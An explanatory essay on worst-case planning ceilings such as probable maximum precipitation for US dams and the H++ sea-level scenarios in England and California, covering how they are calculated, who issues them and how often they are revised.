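# Worst-case planning ceilings: how often to revise them, and who should issue them

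## What a worst-case planning ceiling is and why it gets revised

A planning ceiling is an upper-bound scenario that planners agree to prepare for, or to test their plans against, without claiming that it is likely. Engineers size the spillway of a large dam for the heaviest rain they think could fall upstream. Designers of a coastal power station check the site against the highest sea level scientists cannot rule out, and health officials plan for a worse pandemic than the one they think most probable. The ceiling is called "probable maximum precipitation" for rain, "credible maximum scenario" in British climate planning, and "reasonable worst-case scenario" in the UK's national risk assessment. The practice began in hydrology after the flood of March 1913 on the Miami River in Ohio, when local engineers set out to estimate the largest rainfall possible over their basin (National Academies,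 *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation*, 2024).

An official body reissues a ceiling when it formally publishes a replacement, whether the new figure is higher, lower or the same. Some ceilings stand for decades, while others come up for reissue every few years. The UK government's latest list of national worst cases, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026, after editions in 2023 and 2025. How often to reissue ceilings, and who should do it, is an old question for dams and coasts. It is a newer one for artificial intelligence, which the British government already monitors for its effect on other risks, such as making cyber attacks faster and cheaper.

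### Forecasts, percentiles and design standards

A worst-case planning ceiling describes what to be ready for, whereas a forecast describes what its maker expects to happen and can turn out too high or too low. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) says its worst cases are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". That does not make them remote. In the current pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill, and the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the chance of such an event at 5 to 25% over the next five years, the period it uses for risks without a malicious cause.

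A high percentile is easy to confuse with a ceiling, because both sit at the top of a range. The Environment Agency's *Flood risk assessments*, the guidance that English developers use, gives both for sea level. Its "upper end" allowance is the 95th percentile, meaning that 5% of the projections in the range exceed it. For south-east England, the yearly rates at that level add up to about 1.15 metres by 2100. The ceiling, known as H++ ("high plus plus"), is 1.9 metres by 2100 and has no percentile attached. The 5% share of projections equals the real chance of a higher sea only if the models include every process that matters, and a ceiling exists largely because they may not. For river flow, however, the agency has no separate ceiling and tells developers to use the 95th percentile as the credible maximum.

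A design standard is the load that a structure must withstand before a regulator will approve it, usually with a stated probability. The UK government's *Planning Practice Guidance Flood Risk and Coastal Change* (2025) defines the "design flood" for ordinary development as a river flood with a 1% chance each year or a tidal flood with a 0.5% chance, plus an allowance for climate change. The Office for Nuclear Regulation and Environment Agency's *Principles for Flood and Coastal Erosion Risk Management* (2022) sets a stricter standard for nuclear sites, a flood with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year.

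The British ceiling is an addition to these standards, which the Environment Agency calls a "sensitivity test". A developer need not build for 1.9 metres at the outset but should show that the site could adapt to it, for instance by leaving a strip of land behind a flood bank so the bank can be raised later. In the United States, by contrast, engineers have designed high-hazard dams and nuclear plants to the rainfall ceiling itself for more than 75 years, so the ceiling and the design standard are often the same number. A reissue therefore matters much more there, because a higher figure may mean that a dam owner needs a new spillway, rather than just a wider strip of reserved land as in England.

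### Deep uncertainty

Planners use worst-case ceilings under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would give them. If the odds were reliable, planners could instead pick an acceptable chance of failure and build to it. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also counts disagreement over how to value the possible outcomes as deep uncertainty, but a ceiling does little to settle that disagreement.

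Suppose a town sits below a mountain lake held back by a ridge of old glacial rubble. One engineer thinks the ridge is solid and puts the chance of collapse at 1 in 1,000 a year. Another suspects that ice inside the ridge is melting and puts it at 1 in 20. No record of similar ridges is long enough to show who is right. Averaging the two gives roughly 1 in 40, which neither engineer believes and which would change if the town hired a third. But they agree on how much water the lake holds, and both calculate that if it all came down at once, it would be 4 metres deep at the town bridge. The town can plan for that depth while the engineers still disagree about the ridge.

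The science writer Sidik reports substantial uncertainty about how quickly polar ice sheets could collapse, which makes the top of the sea-level range especially hard for coastal planners to use. For this reason, Arnell, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) do not attach likelihoods to the worst cases in *High-Impact Low-Likelihood Climate Scenarios for Risk Assessment in the UK*. They offer storylines, which are physically consistent paths into the future, and claim only that each is plausible.

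The lake is an easier case than most because its volume sets a firm limit. Elsewhere, somebody has to decide which extremes to leave out. The British government defines its reasonable worst case as the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". Under a Cabinet Office method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a scenario should be "challenging yet plausible". Both tests require a rough sense of probability, which the experts could not agree on. A ceiling therefore makes planning less dependent on probability estimates but does not eliminate the need for them, and two careful bodies with the same evidence can set different ceilings because they disagree about which extremes are plausible.

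Headroom and lead time also determine how much a change of ceiling matters. Headroom is the distance between the present state of the world and the ceiling. If the highest flood on record at the town bridge reached 1.5 metres, the headroom is 2.5 metres. Lead time is how long users need to change their plans or defences after a ceiling changes. The town might need eight years to design, fund and build a wall. Major coastal defences take decades to plan and build, according to a scientist whose comments the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, collected in July 2026. A correct ceiling can still come too late if the water uses up the headroom before the defences are finished.

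### Who produces, issues, uses and challenges a ceiling

Scientists produce the evidence, and an issuing authority turns it into the figure that regulators expect planners to use. Users, such as dam owners, hospitals and power companies, build or plan around that figure, and challengers look for flaws in it.

In practice one body often has several of these jobs. The Environment Agency issues the English sea-level ceiling and checks whether developers have applied it. It also worked with the Met Office, the national weather service, on the proposed replacement described in *A New Framework to Explore High-End Sea Level Rise for the UK* (Weeks, Allison and colleagues, 2025). The national risk assessment divides the work more clearly. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which assesses its likelihood and impact.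 Panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then review the result. In January 2021 the Cabinet Office also commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method itself, according to the academy's *Building resilience*. This was a real outside challenge, although the Cabinet Office, which issues the assessment, chose the reviewer.

A body does not become the issuing authority just by publishing a ceiling. Since American federal agencies stopped updating the national rainfall ceilings, many states have paid for their own. The federal energy regulator has generally accepted the state ceilings, but the Army Corps of Engineers still relies on the older federal figures or on studies of single sites. As a result, two engineers in the same state can use different ceilings for the same storm.

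Issuers and intervals vary widely even among well-known ceilings.

| Ceiling | Issuer | Usual interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme rainfall for US dams | Federal weather service until 1999; since then, many states | Irregular; more than 60 years in some regions |
| Extreme sea level, UK | Environment Agency (for England) | None fixed; present figure dates from 2009 |
| Pandemic worst case, UK | Cabinet Office, with the department that owns the risk | Formerly two years; now a rolling process |
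| Japan's largest earthquake | Japanese government | Irregular; roughly a decade |
| Highest climate emissions scenario | International groups of climate researchers | Roughly once per round of global climate modelling |

The rainfall entry is due to change. US law now calls for a plan to update the national estimates at least every ten years, according to the text on FindLaw.

### Too low and too high

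If a ceiling is too low and an event exceeds it, users who relied on it have defences that fail in the event they were meant for, and often no second plan. Losses can be large when water overwhelms a structure such as a dam. Record rain at Rapid City, South Dakota, on 9 June 1972 led to the failure of Canyon Lake Dam and 238 deaths.

A ceiling can also be too high. Money then goes into flood defences that no flood will reach, when it could have paid for protection against something else. Or users decide that the figure is absurd and stop planning for it, which leaves them no safer than a low ceiling would. The British government leaves out the most unlikely extremes to keep preparations proportionate. But neglect is poor evidence that a ceiling is too high, because people also ignore well-founded ceilings. Arnell and colleagues cite a House of Lords committee that found a British bias against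 low-likelihood, high-impact risks in general, and the expert comments on sea level include a plea to treat the higher storylines as real possibilities "rather than unlikely scare stories".

A ceiling that is too high is harder to detect than one that is too low. A disaster exposes a low ceiling and leads to an inquiry, but an excessive ceiling may never be noticed, because the years in which nothing reaches it look exactly like years of good protection. The National Academies call the rainfall ceiling a successful standard because floods beyond the design criteria very rarely cause failures, but that record fits an excessive ceiling as well as a well-judged one. An issuing authority that learns only from visible failures will therefore tend to correct its low ceilings and leave its high ones unchanged.

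### Why the number changes

Ten years after the first ceiling, the council of the town below the lake reissues it at 5 metres instead of 4. Residents will want to know whether they are in more danger, but they can't tell from the figure alone, because at least four different histories could have led to it.

Suppose first that a sonar survey has found the lake deeper than the old maps showed. This is new evidence about the hazard. The danger was 5 metres all along, so the existing defences were always too low, and the council should ask what else the old maps got wrong. The case for revising the British sea-level ceiling is similar. Weeks and colleagues write that the 2009 scenario does not reflect current science on how ice sheets become unstable.

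Now suppose that the survey was right, but meltwater has been filling the lake at the rate both engineers predicted. Nobody has learned anything new, so the council could have published the 5 metres, with its date, ten years earlier. A ceiling can also become outdated while its number stays the same. The H++ figure stops at 2100, but the Environment Agency tells developers to assume that a new home will last at least 100 years. On that assumption, every home built now will still be standing after the period the ceiling covers.

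In another version, the lake has not changed, but the town has built warehouses across the flood plain. The same water would now stand deeper at the bridge because it has less room to spread. This is a change in exposure or protection, and it is up to the town's own planners to remedy it. Such changes can also lower a ceiling, for example when engineers cut a channel that drains part of the lake.

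The council's worst-case flood depth can also rise because the definition has changed. If the council used to measure depth at the bridge and now measures it at the lowest doorstep in town, which is a metre further down, the figure rises by a metre. No one is in greater danger than before, so a wall built in response would be a waste.

An unchanged number can mislead just as badly. If the survey adds a metre and the new drainage channel takes a metre away, the council will reissue the ceiling at 4 metres. A resident who assumes nothing has changed will not know that the town now depends on keeping the channel clear.

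Reissues often combine new evidence with changes of definition. In July 2021 the Environment Agency published new allowances for peak river flow, based on newer climate projections. It also changed the definitions in the same update, by switching from large river basins to the smaller catchments within them and revising the rules on which percentile to apply. A developer who compared the old and new figures for one site could not have told how much of the difference came from the climate science. The British government attributes the changes in its 2026 register, in general terms, to a changing risk landscape, better understanding, and its own efforts to strengthen resilience and deter threats. It does not list changes of definition. These are the changes most likely to be mistaken for new information about the hazard, so anyone who uses a ceiling's past movements to judge whether experts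 tend to start too low or too high has to remove their effect first.

There are four main views on how to keep a ceiling up to date. The first is to keep it fixed, because if there is a physical maximum, a good estimate of it should rarely change, and users gain a stable target to build against. The second is to revise it on a published schedule, so that no one has to win an argument to start a review. The third is to name certain observations in advance and require the issuing authority to review the ceiling whenever one of them occurs. The fourth is to replace the single number with a set of scenarios, from which users take the ones that would break their own plans.

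## The case for a physical maximum that rarely changes

Probable maximum precipitation (PMP), the American rainfall ceiling, is in theory the greatest depth of rain physically possible over an area of a given size, at a given place and time of year, within a given number of hours. The case for rarely changing it starts from the idea that nature sets the limit. The hydrologist Robert Horton, whom the National Academies quote in their history of the method, argued that a small stream can no more produce a Mississippi flood than "an ordinary barnyard fowl" can lay an egg three feet across. If rain has a limit of that kind, planners can ignore the odds of reaching it and need to revise the figure only to correct mistakes in the estimate.

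Stability also saves dam owners money. A large dam can last a century, far longer than most scientific estimates of extreme rain. Prado Dam in southern California dates from 1941, and in 2024 the Army Corps of Engineers was still completing designs to correct weaknesses in its spillway. Private owners hold 44% of the country's 16,564 high-hazard dams, those whose failure would probably kill someone, and local governments hold another 32%. Few of these owners could afford to rebuild a spillway every time the estimates changed. Frequent revision can also reward delay. If the ceiling rose by 10% in one decade and fell by 15% in the next, an owner who stalled would have avoided paying for concrete that the later figure did not require.

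A single standard also treats owners alike. The World Meteorological Organization's 1973 manual on PMP claimed that using one procedure across a whole region would "approach uniformity in design, safety and cost". Two owners in the same valley must plan for the same storm, and neither can bargain with the regulator over how much risk is acceptable. The manual also dismissed climatic trends as too slow to matter compared with the other uncertainties in the estimate.

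### From a record storm to a ceiling

The calculation begins with a catalogue of the largest storms on record. Official rain gauges often missed the worst of the rain, so surveyors measured the water in any container that had stood outside. According to the National Academies, the record of 780 mm in four and a half hours near Smethport, Pennsylvania, in July 1942 came from a mason jar. Another record, 560 mm in two and three-quarter hours at D'Hanis, Texas, in 1935, came from a cattle trough.

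Analysts then ask how much rain the same storm could have dropped in moister air. Rainfall depends on how much moisture the air holds, how fast the air rises, how much of the moisture falls as rain and how long the storm lasts. Nobody measured the rising air in the older storms. Meteorologists therefore assume that at least one storm in the catalogue came close to the most powerful and efficient that nature can produce, and they scale up only the moisture:

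scaled rainfall = observed rainfall × (maximum moisture for that place and season ÷ moisture in the storm)

Moisture here means "precipitable water", the depth of water that would collect if all the vapour in a column of air condensed. For old storms, analysts usually infer it from the near-ground dew point, the temperature at which vapour starts to condense.

Suppose a storm dropped 300 mm of rain in 24 hours while the air held 50 mm of precipitable water, and the air there could hold at most 70 mm at that time of year. The ratio is 70 ÷ 50, or 1.4, so the scaled rainfall is 300 × 1.4 = 420 mm. Analysts normally cap the ratio at 1.5 to avoid exaggerating the rainfall, although the National Academies found no clear justification for that number.

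The storm did not fall on the dam, so meteorologists must decide whether it could have. If they think so, they move it to the dam's valley and adjust it for local conditions. If the air there could hold at most 63 mm of moisture, a tenth less than where the storm fell, the rainfall estimate would drop to 378 mm. Mountains would require further corrections. If the two places are alike, the estimate stays at 420 mm.

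The analysts do the same for every other storm that could have reached the valley. Suppose two of them come out at 350 mm and 390 mm. The analysts plot the results for a range of durations and storm areas, then draw a smooth curve, called an envelope, over the highest points. The curve also fills gaps where the catalogue has no large storm. For 24 hours of rain over this valley, the curve must be at least 420 mm, so the two smaller storms don't affect it. Engineers then calculate the flood this rain would cause and check that the dam could survive it.

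### How much depends on one storm

The method uses the largest result, so a single new storm can raise the ceiling. If 350 mm fell next year in air with a moisture ratio of 1.3, the scaled figure would be 455 mm and the ceiling would rise by 8%. Storms with scaled figures below the current ceiling would not change it, however many there were. Real ceilings also depend on single storms. A June 1964 storm in northern Montana, which broke two dams and killed 19 people, set the federal figure for much of the Rocky Mountain region.

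A storm can show that a ceiling is too low only if somebody measures it. Surveyors studied the D'Hanis storm closely because people had died, and the Smethport storm because it had wrecked railways. Funding for such surveys dwindled as federal dam building ended in the early 1980s. Three of the rainfall records in the catalogue date from 1935, 1942 and 1947, when dam building was a federal priority, and the National Academies doubt that this is entirely a coincidence. If no recorded storm has exceeded a ceiling for decades, a shortage of measurements may be part of the reason.

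If the method stays the same, adding storms to the record can never lower the ceiling. Lowering it requires changing a judgement, most often about where else a storm could have struck. Federal meteorologists decided that the Smethport storm could have struck anywhere along a belt of roughly 1,000 miles from northern Alabama to central New York, but could not have crossed the Appalachians. The National Academies call that boundary plausible but found no compelling scientific argument for it. Yet over much of the eastern United States, the ceiling for storms shorter than a day depends heavily on which side of the boundary a dam is on.

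Past revisions were often large, as figures from the National Academies show.

| Region | Revised figures issued | Change from earlier figures |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern United States | 1978 | Up 10 to 30% since 1947 |
| Rocky Mountains, high elevations | 1988 | Down 10 to more than 40% |
| Pacific Northwest, 47 watersheds (24 hours, June) | 1994 | −52% to +48%, average −13% |
| California, 38 watersheds (24 hours) | 1999 | −32% to +41%, average 0 |
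| Colorado and New Mexico, averages by zone | 2018 | −62% to +27% |

A natural limit is unlikely to have halved in a few decades, so most of this movement must come from the estimates. Although the average change in California was zero, an individual owner's figure may have risen or fallen by a third. The stability that people cite in defense of PMP therefore comes more from the long gaps between revisions than from the calculation itself.

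### What happened after 1999

The federal weather service published its first PMP map for a large region in 1947 and its last regional study, for California, in 1999. The updates stopped because federal agencies cut their funding through the 1990s and then ended it, not because a review had found the old figures still sound. The National Academies report that some regions have gone more than 60 years without an update. The ceiling for the Carolinas still comes from a 1978 report, and accounting for Hurricanes Fran, Floyd, Matthew and Florence, which all came later, could change it substantially.

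By 2024, according to the National Academies, consultants had produced revised figures for 16 states and Puerto Rico. They added radar measurements and finer maps, and built software that calculates average rainfall over any drainage basin. They mostly kept the old method, but several eastern states got ceilings 20 to 60% below the federal ones, mainly because the consultants assumed that Smethport and a few other crucial storms could have occurred only within smaller areas. In the worked example, deciding that the 420 mm storm could not have reached the valley would lower the ceiling to 390 mm, a 7% cut with no new measurements.

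Some of these reductions may well be improvements, because the old regional maps gave high values even to places that local terrain protects. But many of the state studies also left out the envelope, dividing the land into fixed zones without smoothing the results across the boundaries. As a result, the values on the maps for Virginia, Texas and other states jump abruptly between neighbouring places. This undermines much of the argument about equal treatment. A common standard needs somebody to maintain it, and once the federal agencies stopped, owners on either side of a boundary could have to plan for quite different storms.

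Only Colorado has written climate change into its official use of PMP. Its rule adds 7% for the extra moisture expected between 2020 and 2070, and engineers have applied it to the enlargement of Gross Reservoir and to the new Chimney Hollow Dam. In the worked example, it would raise 420 mm to about 449 mm. A 7% rise over 50 years is small compared with a 20 to 60% cut from a change of judgement, which partly supports the old claim that climatic trends matter less than other errors. But the climate adjustment is upward everywhere, so omitting it increases the error of any ceiling that is already too low.

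Meanwhile, some of the main users were moving away from using a maximum. Federal dam agencies increasingly estimate how often floods of each size occur, how a dam would respond and how many people would die. In 2019, the American Nuclear Society, whose standards guide the industry, replaced PMP as its design flood standard with an analysis of flood probabilities.

### The 2024 review and its new definition

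In 2024 a National Academies committee concluded that there was not yet a compelling physical or statistical case for an upper bound on rainfall, and called the question "at best unsettled". The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the weather service's parent agency, now leads the work on new estimates and said in 2024 that it would investigate whether such limits exist. Even if a limit exists, the method for estimating probable maximum precipitation (PMP) may not find it. Rain near Prescott, Arizona, in September 1983 reached 1.14 times the PMP for widespread storms, measured over six hours and 100 square kilometres.

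The moisture step is particularly weak because it assumes that 40% more moisture brings 40% more rain, even though extra moisture also appears to strengthen the winds that feed a storm. Research reviewed by the National Academies suggests that the heaviest one-hour rainfalls grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as moisture does. If that held for an increase this large, 40% more moisture would bring 60 to 80% more rain. Short bursts matter because half of the country's high-hazard dams have drainage areas smaller than 20 square kilometres, which one thunderstorm can cover.

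The committee proposed redefining probable maximum precipitation (PMP) as the depth of rain with an extremely low chance of being exceeded in any year, for a particular place, area and duration, during a stated climate period. PMP would no longer be defined as a maximum, and a figure calculated for the climate of 2030 would eventually need revising.

Somebody must then choose the probability. Rough estimates put the chance of exceeding today's PMP at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million a year, depending on the place and the type of storm. The National Academies calculate that if every high-hazard dam had a ceiling at the 1-in-10,000 level, about two dams a year would face catastrophic failure, which the public would probably not accept. The committee left the choice to federal and state agencies working with dam safety officials.

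Using a probability also brings back the problem that led planners to adopt ceilings. Rainfall records cover only tens to hundreds of years, far too short to count events that happen once in 100,000 years. For Whittier Narrows Dam in California, the average estimate of the chance of exceeding PMP is about 1 in 21,000 a year, but the uncertainty spans a factor of nearly 1,000. The new definition is more accurate in allowing for a larger storm, but for now the probabilities are too uncertain for planners to use them to decide how large a spillway should be.

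The committee proposes moving in stages. Over the next several years, NOAA would improve the present method by digitising the old storm catalogue, adding radar data and using weather models to reconstruct the storms that set today's ceilings. It would also adjust for warming, most simply by adding about 7% more rain per degree Celsius. A separate Model Evaluation Project would test whether very detailed climate models can reproduce extreme storms. If they can, scientists would run them many times from slightly different starting conditions to simulate far more years of weather than any gauge has recorded, then use statistics to estimate the depth of rain at the chosen probability.

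The National Academies hope that such estimates will be possible within a decade. They also want officials to check the probability of the improved old-style figures before choosing the new probability, partly to avoid a sudden jump when the method changes. The committee warned that large jumps would create major problems for users and could undermine confidence in the new methods. Defenders of a fixed ceiling had always made the same argument for stability.

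### The PRECIP Act and NOAA's progress

Congress had already required NOAA, in the PRECIP Act of December 2022, to consult on a plan for updating the national estimates. The first update is due by June 2030, six years after the National Academies' report of 18 June 2024, and later updates must follow at least every ten years. Each update must take account of a changing climate. The act also gave NOAA two years from the report, until June 2026, to publish a National Guidance Document for the consultants who carry out PMP studies and the regulators who review them.

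The funding is less certain than the dates. NOAA's public project page, *Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation Modernization*, lists the first estimates for release by June 2030 only "if fully funded". The project began with money from the 2021 infrastructure law. NOAA expected that money to last until September 2026, and at the end of 2025 it did not know what would replace it. In the October 2026 *Project Updates*, Mahoney (2026) thanks a support team whose time on the project ended with the 2026 fiscal year.

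The team has digitised 40 storms from 1996 to 2024 and expects to finish the first of its detailed climate simulations by early or mid-2027. The Army Corps is building its own database, with about 1,190 storms from the old federal reports. But the working group that will help settle the new definition still exists only as a draft plan, and Mahoney does not mention the guidance document, which was due four months earlier. NOAA has issued no new ceilings, and less than four years remain before the deadline.

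### What defenders of the old method reply

Defenders have long argued that PMP does not need to be a true maximum. The World Meteorological Organization's 1986 manual says that "whatever the philosophical objections to the concept", experts have examined the results and judged them suitable for design, with virtually no risk of a larger storm. The safety record is consistent with that view, although it would look equally good if the figures were too high. This argument justifies PMP as an engineering convention, but it removes the best reason for expecting the number to stay the same, because engineers can revise a convention whenever they learn more.

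Weather service scientists answered in their 1994 and 1999 reports that they maximised only the moisture in PMP and held the other factors at lesser values. That is a fair answer to some critics, who suspected that PMP combines so many extremes that the result is absurd. But the method can still produce an estimate that is too low, as the Prescott storm showed.

The most practical defence is that nobody has had a clearly better method. Partly for that reason, an earlier National Academies review, in 1994, found flaws in PMP but no compelling argument for immediate, widespread change. In 2009 the World Meteorological Organization still considered weather models too inaccurate for estimating PMP. Models have improved greatly since then, but the 2024 committee itself cautioned that finer detail does not guarantee a suitable model. Until the Model Evaluation Project has results, it is reasonable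 to keep using the old calculation.

Australia has kept calculating probable maximum precipitation (PMP) without insisting that it is a maximum. Its guidance has attached probabilities to PMP since 1987 and allows for a storm that could exceed the figure. The estimates can also change while the method stays the same. The basic moisture equation has not changed since the 1940s, and the U.S. National Weather Service used it in 1978 to raise the ceilings for the eastern United States.

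## The case for revising on a published schedule

The American rainfall ceilings went decades without an update, and a dam owner who looked up an old figure could not tell whether anyone had checked it recently. Supporters of a published schedule want to remove that doubt by having a named body reissue the ceiling at fixed intervals, whatever has happened in the meantime. The PRECIP Act's ten-year rule for rainfall follows this approach but has not yet produced a ceiling. California committed to a similar schedule for sea level in 2018 and has since completed one full cycle.

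A fixed revision date helps users budget. Suppose a port must start building a quay in 2027 and knows the next sea-level ceiling is due in 2029. Its engineers can build what they need now, leave room to raise the rest, and set money aside for a redesign in 2030. If the ceiling could change in any year, or never, they would have no reason to reserve the money for one year rather than another.

A schedule also makes an unchanged ceiling informative. If the issuing authority reissues the ceiling at the same height, the port learns that somebody has reviewed the evidence and found no reason to change it. If the date passes without a new issue, the port knows the review is overdue and can complain.

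Officials often have reasons to put off a revision. A higher ceiling angers the people who must pay for it, and a lower one embarrasses whoever defended the old figure. Without a deadline, officials can delay by asking for one more study. A deadline makes the delay visible, although it can't force anyone to publish.

The main weakness of a published schedule is that important results can come out at any time. If one comes out a month after a reissue, users may have to keep using the old ceiling for almost the whole interval until the next reissue.

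### California's four editions

California first issued sea-level guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2013, 2018 and 2024. The California Ocean Protection Council, a cabinet-level state body with no regulatory powers, issues the guidance. Regulators such as the California Coastal Commission, which reviews coastal development, then write the council's figures into their own policies.

The 2013 edition took its scenarios from a National Research Council report and gave no likelihoods. According to the Surfrider Foundation's *California's 2018 Sea Level Rise Update* (2018), planners of a project at Sloat in San Francisco were using a worst case of 5.5 feet (1.7 metres) by 2100, which the Coastal Commission had endorsed. The foundation, which was campaigning for an inland alternative to a pump station upgrade, called the state's next numbers "shocking".

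The California Ocean Protection Council's *State of California Sea-Level Rise Guidance* (2018) attached probabilities to most of its projections, but the council feared that they understated the risk from the West Antarctic ice sheet. It therefore added an extreme scenario of unknown probability for high-stakes, long-term decisions, and called it H++, the same name as the British ceiling. H++ reached 10.2 feet (3.1 metres) by 2100. That was three times the top of the likely range for the San Francisco Bay Area without major emissions cuts, which the science review behind the guidance put at 1.6 to 3.4 feet, as the local news site YubaNet reported.

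The 2018 edition also began the schedule, with the council promising an update at least every five years, and sooner if the science moved quickly. Governor Brown had asked for the 2018 revision in 2016, so the rise to 10.2 feet did not result from a schedule, and the 2024 edition is the only test of whether the promise worked.

The California Ocean Protection Council dropped H++ from its *State of California Sea Level Rise Guidance* (2024), which gives five scenarios. The highest, called High, reaches 6.6 feet (2.0 metres) by 2100, 35% below H++. The ceiling for 2050 fell by 56%, from 2.7 feet to 1.2 feet. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), the council explained that H++ was "not physically plausible" because it assumed too much rise in the near term and a high rate for the rest of the century.

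### The dispute over collapsing ice cliffs

H++ relied on a 2016 paper in which Robert DeConto and David Pollard modelled a rapid collapse of the Antarctic ice sheet. Floating ice shelves around Antarctica hold back the glaciers behind them. In the model, warm air melts the surface of a shelf, and the meltwater runs into cracks and splits the shelf apart. This can leave a tall ice cliff at the water's edge. If the cliff is too tall to support its own weight, it collapses and exposes another cliff, so the ice sheet can retreat much faster than by melting alone.

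California is especially exposed to this process. The gravity of a large ice sheet pulls the surrounding ocean towards it, and as the ice disappears, that water spreads to distant coasts. For every foot that West Antarctic ice adds to the global average sea level, the sea off California rises by about 1.25 feet.

DeConto and colleagues revised the modelling in 2021. They improved the physics and used newer projections of air temperature, which delayed the start of surface melting by about 25 years. Under very high emissions, their middle estimate of Antarctica's contribution to global sea level by 2100 fell from a range of 64 to 105 centimetres in the earlier paper to 34 centimetres. The California Coastal Commission's *Sea Level Rise Policy Guidance* (2024) cites this work as a main reason for the lower scenarios.

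In August 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, assigned "low confidence" to ice-cliff collapse and several other routes to rapid ice loss, meaning that evidence is limited and scientists disagree about how to model them. The panel did not rule these processes out, and it published separate projections that included them, without saying how likely they were.

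The revision changed the timing more than the eventual height. The Coastal Commission points out that sea level rise reaches 10 feet in 2100 under H++ but in 2130 under the High scenario. The commission assumes that critical infrastructure will last at least 100 years, so a sewage works that opens in 2030 could still face 10 feet of rise by the end of its life, but its owner has about 30 more years to prepare. For a building due to come down in 2060, the old ceiling was much too high.

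Some studies published after the IPCC report suggest that rapid ice loss could begin within decades. The California Ocean Protection Council kept its scenarios because most of the resulting sea level rise would probably come after 2100, and because another recent study of high-end estimates stayed within the IPCC's range. The council expects its figures for 2150, which reach as high as 11.9 feet, to be among the most likely to change in a later edition.

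### How the state chose the new ceiling

California adopted the method of a 2022 federal report, *Global and Regional Sea Level Rise Scenarios for the United States*. The IPCC had produced thousands of simulated paths for sea level, using different emissions and different assumptions about ice. The federal agencies set five targets for the global average in 2100, from 0.3 to 2.0 metres, and for each target kept the paths that came within 2 centimetres of it. The middle path in each group became a scenario, which the state's scientists adjusted for California. More than 80% of the paths behind the High scenario combine high emissions with the poorly understood ice processes.

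The 2.0-metre target is therefore a choice about what counts as plausible. The council defines the plausible range as what published research and the IPCC's consensus support, and it admits that scientists still disagree about the upper end. Under that definition, one striking new paper should not be able to raise the ceiling as the 2016 paper did. But an early warning from a single group may also not affect the ceiling until others agree.

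Even so, the new ceiling depends more on that research group's work than the word "consensus" suggests. The California Coastal Commission writes that the federal agencies considered 2.0 metres a reasonable high end because an extreme path in DeConto's revised work reached about that level in 2100.

The state's own evidence allows for a rise of more than 6.6 feet. In the IPCC's very-high-emissions projections that include rapid ice loss, the 95th percentile is 7.5 feet. If the world warms by more than 4°C and rapid ice loss occurs, the council gives an 8% chance of exceeding the High scenario in 2100. With 3°C of warming, roughly where current policies lead, and no rapid ice loss, the chance is below 0.1%. Planners who want to prepare for every rise that scientists cannot rule out would need a higher figure than the state now gives them.

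### Objections to planning for the top figure

The council's lower ceiling, cut by a third, still drew complaints about cost. *Summary of Public Comments and Revisions* (2024) summarises the 42 comments the council received on its draft, including some from cities and counties. Some commenters objected to using the two highest scenarios and warned that the High scenario could hold back adaptation by making projects too expensive or impractical, while others asked why H++ had been removed.

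The council still recommended that the most critical projects withstand the High scenario, but added that this would not be feasible or necessary everywhere. For projects that only need to last until about 2050, it recommends the middle scenario of 0.8 feet, however critical they are. It also included the chances of exceeding each scenario in the planning advice, so that local officials could see how unlikely the top figure is under moderate warming.

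As in England, planners need not build for the ceiling at the outset. The Coastal Commission says it has often approved designs for a smaller rise, with a requirement to adapt later. At Cardiff, in southern California, dunes high enough to protect a coastal highway from the full range of sea-level rise would have blocked the view of the ocean. The commission approved lower dunes because managers could raise them later. Building a bridge higher can also have drawbacks, since it may need larger supports that damage more wetland.

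This flexibility addresses much of the complaint about cost. It also suggests that the excessive H++ figure probably led to more wasted effort on studies than on construction, although a project that followed the figure strictly could have paid too early for decades of protection.

### From new research to local plans

The state took much longer to lower the ceiling than to raise it.

| Step | Raising the ceiling | Lowering the ceiling |
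|---|---|---|
| New ice-sheet modelling | 2016 | 2021 |
| Main scientific review | April 2017 | August 2021 (IPCC) |
| Federal scenarios that the state adopted | None | February 2022 |
| State guidance | March 2018 | June 2024 |
| Coastal Commission policy | November 2018 | November 2024 |

The state issued new guidance 11 months after the 2017 review, but 34 months after the IPCC report. Two revisions are too few to show that officials resist lowering a ceiling, and the two processes differed. According to the council's timeline, *Updating the State of California Sea-Level Rise Guidance Document*, the state commissioned its own review for the 2018 edition and began consulting local governments before that review came out. For the 2024 edition, it used the federal scenarios, which came out six months after the IPCC report.

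Kimball (2024) reports in *Consideration of Adoption of the State of California Sea Level Rise Guidance* that the council and the California Ocean Science Trust, a non-profit that the legislature created, assembled a scientific task force in June 2022 to update the science. Three independent experts reviewed the update, and officials consulted state agencies, local planners and Native American tribes. The council released a draft in January 2024 and took comments for 45 days. These steps improved the guidance and gave users a say, but H++ remained in force throughout. When the California Ocean Science Trust (2023) told the public in October 2023 that the IPCC's findings had made H++ less plausible, planners still had an official document that recommended it for the riskiest projects.

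The Coastal Commission was quicker, adopting the new figures about eight months after the council in 2018 and five months after it in 2024. Local governments are much further behind. A 2023 state law requires every coastal local government to include sea-level plans in its coastal planning documents by 2034, 13 years after the IPCC report. If the council keeps revising its figures every five years, new editions will be due in 2029 and 2034, so a city that starts its plan with the 2024 figures could finish it when the second of these editions is due.

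The council tries to limit this problem by telling cities that they will rarely, if ever, need to redo existing studies. A map of what 5 feet of water would flood remains useful when scientists revise their estimate of when the water will arrive, because the city can keep the map and change the date. This works less well for decisions that depend on the date, such as whether a pump station will wear out before the sea reaches it.

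### Whether the five-year cycle corrected the error

H++ remained in the state guidance for almost 75 months. It was a defensible response to a recent paper about a danger that nobody could dismiss for the first 41 months, but was out of date by the IPCC's account for the other 34. If the council had met its own deadline of March 2023, the figure would still have stayed in place for 19 months after the IPCC report. The schedule therefore explains 19 months of the 34-month delay, and the council's lateness explains the remaining 15.

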